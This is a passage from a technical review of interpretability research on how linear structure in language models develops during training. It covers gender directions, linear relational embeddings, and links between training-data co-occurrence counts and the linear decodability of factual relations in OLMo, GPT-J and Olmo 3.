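| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
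| The word piece *-ists* | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun *woman* | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as *reactions* | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, many of the most important features respond to particular tokens. Later, features for whole grammatical classes replace them. These features continue to appear after accuracy on agreement has leveled off, so the model is still changing how it solves the task. Bayazit and colleagues saw a similar but slower shift in OLMo-1B, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens.

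A related change occurred in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature that detected main verbs only in English, and the features it shared across languages were mostly for punctuation. By 341 billion tokens, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared many more of their most important features. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others, perhaps because their rules of agreement are more complex.

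The shift from tokens to classes could help make offsets parallel. A feature that responds equally to all plural nouns and to no singular ones adds the same vector to every offset from singular to plural, whereas a feature for *-ists* adds its vector only to the offsets of words with that ending. The crosscoder results do not show that the shift has this effect, because a feature for plurals may respond much more strongly to some nouns than to others.

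People named the features by reading the passages that activated them most, so the names are open to interpretation. The researchers also used gradients to estimate the effect of removing each feature, instead of removing the features one at a time and measuring the effect. The shares in the table compare a feature only with itself, so 0.99 for prepositions does not mean that the feature has a large effect.

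### Following gender through training

None of these studies measures whether the offsets between matched words become parallel. Wang and colleagues measured probe scores and gradients, and the others measured the effects of pushes, components or features. The study by She and colleagues comes closest. It took differences between paired prompts and found that the main direction accounted for a growing share of the variation among these differences as training continued. This is at best indirect evidence of parallel offsets, because the pairs were whole scenarios that differed in much more than one concept, and because the main direction is normally found after subtracting the average difference, which removes the part that all the differences share.

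Two other studies follow gender through training. In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the input embeddings of 82 word pairs, such as *he* and *she* or *son* and *daughter*. The classifier's accuracy on words it hadn't been trained on reached about 85% after the LSTM's first pass through the text and 93% after its third.

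The direction kept changing as the classifier improved. At first, no single coordinate of the embeddings revealed a word's gender. The coordinate that would eventually dominate was fixed after about 30% of the first pass, and after four passes it was enough on its own to classify gender with about 90% accuracy. The word2vec theory predicts no preferred coordinate, because rotating all the embeddings leaves the loss unchanged. The difference may arise because an LSTM handles each coordinate of its hidden state separately and this model used the same vectors for input and output.

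The dominant coordinate mainly separated feminine words from all other words, and the remaining coordinates mainly separated masculine ones, so the model did not represent masculine and feminine simply as opposite ends of one scale. An offset from *man* to *woman* would remove a masculine component and add a feminine one. Such offsets could still be parallel if both components were about the same for every pair.

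Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, repeated the approach with BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. They trained it on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words in total. At each checkpoint, they fitted a new classifier using hidden states for 60 gendered word pairs in ordinary sentences, and tested it on words it had not seen. Accuracy rose from 50% to 68% after two passes through the text and exceeded 92% after about 20. Removing the most informative coordinate made almost no difference, unlike in the LSTM.

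The gender direction classified explicitly gendered words very well, but it worked much less well when the model had to infer a word's gender from a pronoun in the sentence. Klein and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and checked which side of the boundary the word for *plumber* fell on. The classifications were far more accurate when the sentence fit the occupation's gender stereotype. Occupation words without a feminine ending tended to fall on the masculine side even when the subject was a woman.

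Accuracy in either study can be high even when the offsets are far from parallel, as in the first section's example of shared and private vectors. Both studies used lists of matched pairs, so calculating the cosines between offsets at each checkpoint would take little extra work. Minegishi and colleagues tracked a related cosine during training, but in a one-layer model that learned about invented entities.

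*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) compares the offsets between gendered words with those between random words in four finished language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-7B. The main direction among the gendered offsets primarily captures gender. Repeating this measurement on OLMo's checkpoints could show when the shared direction starts to stand out and whether it later becomes noisier, as it does in word2vec.

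## How often must a fact appear before its relation becomes linear?

OLMo's training text is public, so researchers can compare what a checkpoint represents with the text it was trained on. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. They found that a relation is usually close to linear once its pairs have appeared together about 1,000 to 4,500 times on average, depending on the model but not on how far training had progressed. "Linear" here is a looser requirement than that the offsets be parallel.

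### One matrix and one shift

A relation links subjects to objects, as "plays the instrument" links Miles Davis to the trumpet. A linear relational embedding, or LRE, approximates the whole relation with one matrix W and one shift b:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o is the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the object. The offset from subject to object is then

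o − s ≈ (W − I)s + b

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If W equals I, the first term vanishes and every pair has the same offset b. A shared parallel offset is therefore the special case in which the matrix does nothing.

For example, suppose *France* is at (1, 1), *Japan* at (−1, 1), *Paris* at (−1, 2) and *Tokyo* at (1, 2). Applying a matrix that flips the sign of the first coordinate and then adding (0, 1) maps each country exactly to its capital. But the offsets from country to capital are (−2, 1) and (2, 1), which have a cosine of −0.6.

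A matrix also helps when many subjects share an object. Adding the same offset to the vectors for Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong can turn both into the vector for *trumpet* only if they are already identical. A matrix can map different vectors to the same one by sending their difference to zero.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) applied LREs, which date from around 2000, to transformers in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They also tested the special case that keeps the shift but replaces the matrix with the identity. This version matched the answers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, much less often than the full LRE did.

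That result does not rule out parallel offsets between words in the same layer. The vectors s and o come from different layers, and the layers in between may rotate or stretch them. An exact LRE preserves parallelograms. The objects for subjects s₁ and s₂ differ by W(s₁ − s₂), so if two pairs of subjects have equal offsets, the corresponding pairs of objects do too.

### Fitting an LRE and scoring it

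The function that maps s to o is not linear, but it is smooth, so it is approximately linear over a short distance. Hernandez and colleagues take eight examples of a relation and calculate the Jacobian for each, a table of the rates at which each coordinate of o changes with each coordinate of s. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average, over the same examples, of o minus the Jacobian times s.

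In one dimension, suppose one example has s = 1, o = 3 and a slope of 2, and another has s = 3, o = 6 and a slope of 1. Then W is the average slope, 1.5, and b is the average of 3 − 2 × 1 and 6 − 1 × 3, which is 2. For a new subject at s = 2, the LRE predicts o = 1.5 × 2 + 2 = 5. In practice the slopes are too small, so the researchers multiply W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's most probable token matches the model's. It exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested in GPT-J.

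Causality tests the LRE in reverse. To make the model answer *guitar* for Miles Davis, one takes the vector o′ from a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and adds

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the hidden state for Miles Davis. In the one-dimensional example, raising o from 5 to 8 takes a change of 3/1.5 = 2 in s. A real W has many weak directions, which an exact inverse would amplify enormously, so the researchers use an approximate inverse that keeps only the strong ones. Causality is the share of such edits after which the new object becomes the model's top prediction.

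Merullo and colleagues rely mainly on causality because faithfulness can be high even when the LRE contains nothing about the relation. Early in training, a model may give nearly the same answer for every subject, and an LRE with a matrix of zeros and the right shift would reproduce that answer.

A model that recalls facts correctly may still lack a good LRE for their relation. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried was more than 6% faithful for that relation.

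### Counting facts in the training text

Merullo and colleagues used 25 factual relations from the same collection, covering 10,488 different subjects and objects. They left out the relation from landmarks to continents because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They fitted LREs to OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B at eight points in training, between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. For each relation, they used the same eight examples at every checkpoint, even where the model got some of them wrong.

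For each checkpoint, the researchers counted the training sequences up to that point that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. These sequences are much longer than word2vec's windows, and one can mention both Miles Davis and a trumpet without stating that Davis played it. Earlier work had found that such counts are still a good proxy for how often a text states a fact. For GPT-J, the researchers had only the finished model and counts of whole documents in the Pile that contained both subject and object.

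In the OLMo models, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation. The correlation was 0.66 with how often the subjects appeared and 0.59 with how often the objects did. The researchers then looked for the count above which average causality exceeded 0.9:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

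The paper's abstract reverses the first two figures, giving about 1,000 for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for GPT-J. Either way, the smallest model needed the most exposure. Merullo and colleagues think model size may have an effect but do not draw a conclusion from three models.

The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they do not show how often one particular fact must appear. An average of 2,000 could come from ten pairs that each occur 2,000 times, or from one pair that occurs 20,000 times and nine that never do. The 0.9 cutoff is also a choice, and some relations below the threshold are linear too.

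Relations above the threshold had high causality at every checkpoint, including the first. If a fact's occurrences are spread evenly over training, the threshold gives a rough estimate of when each relation becomes linear. In OLMo-7B, a relation whose pairs average about 97,000 co-occurrences over 2 trillion tokens would pass the threshold by 41 billion tokens. One that averages 2,000 would have only about 41 co-occurrences by then and would pass at the end of training. Common relations would therefore become linear long before rare ones, even though both need the same number of co-occurrences.

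The first OLMo checkpoint, at 41 billion tokens, is late compared with the events in the previous section. Pythia has been trained on about the same amount of text by step 20,000. The most common relations were already linear at OLMo's first checkpoint, so the study cannot show how they became linear.

### Accuracy without linearity, and the reverse

Stars and constellations are the clearest case of accuracy without linearity. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. On average, each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times in the training text. Some star names may contain the answer. Rho01 Cnc, for instance, is in Cancer, which astronomers abbreviate as Cnc, so a model could answer correctly by learning the abbreviations, without learning much about individual stars.

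In other relations, linearity developed before accuracy. At one point in training, causality for the relation between foods and their countries of origin was 65%, while five-shot accuracy was 42%. Faithfulness and causality compare the LRE with the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, so a model can use a consistent linear map from foods to countries and still match many foods to the wrong country. Such gaps narrowed as training continued, and in the final model the two scores differed by 11 percentage points on average.

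A relation's linearity also predicts how well a model can build on the facts it recalls. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave arbitrary new labels to the answers of known relations, such as *crab* for Europe and *zebra* for Asia. They fine-tuned models on facts such as "Paris → crab", without revealing the rule, and tested whether the models answered *crab* for Munich. The better a linear probe could read a relation's original answers before fine-tuning, the better the models did on that relation, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 within each of 11 models.

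The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the model's accuracy on the original relation, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. Linear readability therefore does not only reflect how often a model has seen the subjects. However, the controls did not include how often each subject appears together with its answer, the count that best predicted causality in OLMo.

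### Guessing the training text from the model

If frequent relations tend to be linear, linearity might be useful for estimating how often terms appeared in unpublished training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate these counts. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer. The other also used faithfulness, causality and two related scores. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

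On relations not used for fitting, the version with LRE scores predicted the frequency of objects in OLMo-7B's training text correctly about 70% of the time. The version without them did barely better than guessing. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, its predictions were off by a factor of about 67, compared with about 8 for the version with the scores.

A harder test was to fit the random forest on one model and apply it to another, correcting for the amount of text each had seen:

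| Count to predict | Tested on | With LRE scores | Without LRE scores | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject with object | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject with object | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The results varied by 7 to 17 points, so only the first row shows a convincing advantage over guessing the average. The last row shows essentially none, even though causality correlates most strongly with co-occurrence. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the co-occurrence counts are bunched around their average, which makes guessing the average hard to beat.

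Some estimates were good. When asked where Emma Watson went to university, the predicted count for *Brown University* was 57,867 and the true count was 80,660. For Nvidia's chief executive, the predicted count was 575 and the true count was 1,603. Predictions for constellations were especially poor, and the choice of subject could change an estimate considerably.

OLMo-7B and GPT-J are also similar in size. OLMo-1B's threshold was four times GPT-J's, so a random forest fitted on a small model would probably give misleading counts for a much larger one, and vice versa.

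### Does frequency make a relation linear?

Merullo and colleagues measured a correlation across 25 relations that differ in more than frequency. Many texts mention countries with their largest cities, and few mention celebrities with their mothers, but there are also few countries and many possible names of mothers. Hernandez and colleagues had noticed that the least linear relations were those whose answers are names of people or companies, and they suspected that such large sets of answers are harder to encode linearly. Extra checkpoints do not solve this problem, because they only add measurements of the same relations.

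A later study of a newer model found a weaker link. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted LREs to 28 relations in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The two sets of correlations differ considerably:

| How often the text contains | Causality in OLMo (Merullo and colleagues) | Faithfulness in Olmo 3 (Rohweder and colleagues) |
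|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| The subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| The object | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Rohweder and colleagues did not directly replicate the original study. They scored faithfulness instead of causality, counted whole documents instead of training sequences, included some different relations, and compared ranks instead of raw values. With only 28 relations, a true correlation anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.7 could easily produce a measured value of 0.46. They did not estimate a threshold, so their Olmo 3 results neither support nor correct the original figures. But the results make it less certain that co-occurrence matters more than the frequency of the object alone.

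Some of the disagreement may come from how faithfulness is measured, since it counts only the first token of an answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked the model where 91 people had studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them, and an LRE could match that first token without identifying any university. Two relations about years at first had perfect scores only because both the LRE and the model predicted a space before the digits. Correcting this lowered the scores to 0.74 and 0.79.

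The same study includes a small comparison within each type of relation. It covers 22 countries for which Olmo 3 knew both the capital and the largest city. The LRE for capitals was right for 7 of the 9 countries in the original collection, but for only 5 of the other 13, which the researchers had added and which are rarer in text. For example, it gave Paris as the capital of Ivory Coast and Morocco. The LRE for largest cities had the same scores. This fits the idea that frequency matters, but a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time even if frequency made no difference.

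Rohweder and colleagues instead favor the explanation that a relation is linear if its answers are salient, meaning that the subject readily evokes them. To measure this, they averaged Jacobians under the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filling the blank with other entities of the same type as the subject. They then checked how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer to the actual question, such as what a country's capital is. This ranking uses no examples of the relation, yet its correlation with faithfulness was 0.74 in Olmo 3, higher than that of any count they tried. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

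Salience and frequency are compatible explanations. Thousands of mentions of *France* and *Paris* together could make Paris salient for France, which would in turn make the relation linear. Salience could also explain exceptions in both directions, since two things can appear together often without one being what the other is known for.

### A warning from word embeddings

Word2vec has a similar correlation with frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues list the accuracy and the median number of co-occurrences for 14 types of analogy:

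| Type of analogy | Median co-occurrences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and US states | 4,483 | 74.4% |
| Capitals, common countries | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Capitals, all countries | 980 | 93.2% |
| Comparatives (*good*, *better*) | 194.5 | 87.2% |
| Superlatives (*good*, *best*) | 100.5 | 75.7% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 46 | 50.0% |
| Currencies | 19 | 9.2% |

Across the 14 types, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.71. There is no clear threshold, since comparatives do better than cities and states despite having less than a twentieth as many co-occurrences.

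However, Chiang et al. and Korchinski et al. found that word embeddings lose little analogy accuracy without the co-occurrences of the matched pairs. A pair's frequency can therefore predict parallel structure well without being its main cause. Words that often appear together tend to be common, so their co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary are also well measured.

The same could be true of OLMo, though direct mentions probably matter more for facts. A model can learn that *queen* is feminine from thousands of neighboring words, but it would have little besides direct statements from which to learn who a company's chief executive is.

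The word2vec theory also doesn't predict a threshold in raw counts. The entries of M* are ratios, so doubling the text while keeping its proportions changes neither the entries nor the order of the modes. The matching log-odds in Jiang and colleagues' theory also depend on proportions. More text makes those proportions more reliable and gives the model more training steps on each fact. Either effect could produce a threshold like the one in OLMo, and the existing measurements cannot separate the two.

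### Changing the counts

The direct test would be to retrain a language model on text in which some facts have been made rarer or more common, then fit the LREs again. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes the first half of this experiment. Adding documents relevant to a fact made a model more likely to learn it, and removing them made it less likely, though models sometimes failed to learn a fact despite the additions or learned it despite the removals. The experiment measured whether the model learned the fact, and no retraining study seems to have measured how linear the relation became.

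Such a study would need accurate counts of how often each fact appears. Searching for exact names misses a document that calls Miles Davis "the trumpeter", and wrongly includes one about another person with the same name. *LMEnt* (2025) estimates these counts more accurately by identifying mentions of entities instead. Models recalled frequent facts better by this measure too, but frequency alone did not determine which facts they learned or forgot. When a fact first appears in training may also matter. If so, the finding that the stage of training makes no difference to linearity may not extend to learning the facts themselves.

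Usefulness may matter as well as frequency. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* analyzes models that have too few dimensions to keep every combination of inputs. In the simplest case, whether a combination becomes linearly readable depends on its frequency multiplied by how much it helps predict the next token, so a combination ten times as common as another but a tenth as useful would have no advantage. Experiments on artificial data, trained transformers and pretrained language models support this prediction.

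A retraining experiment could also test this. Researchers could add the same number of sentences about countries and their currencies to two training sets, putting the country first in one set and the currency first in the other. The co-occurrence counts would be the same, but only the sentences added to the first set would give the model practice at predicting currencies from countries. If only the first set made the relation from country to currency more linear, co-occurrence counts would be a stand-in for how often a model has to predict the fact.
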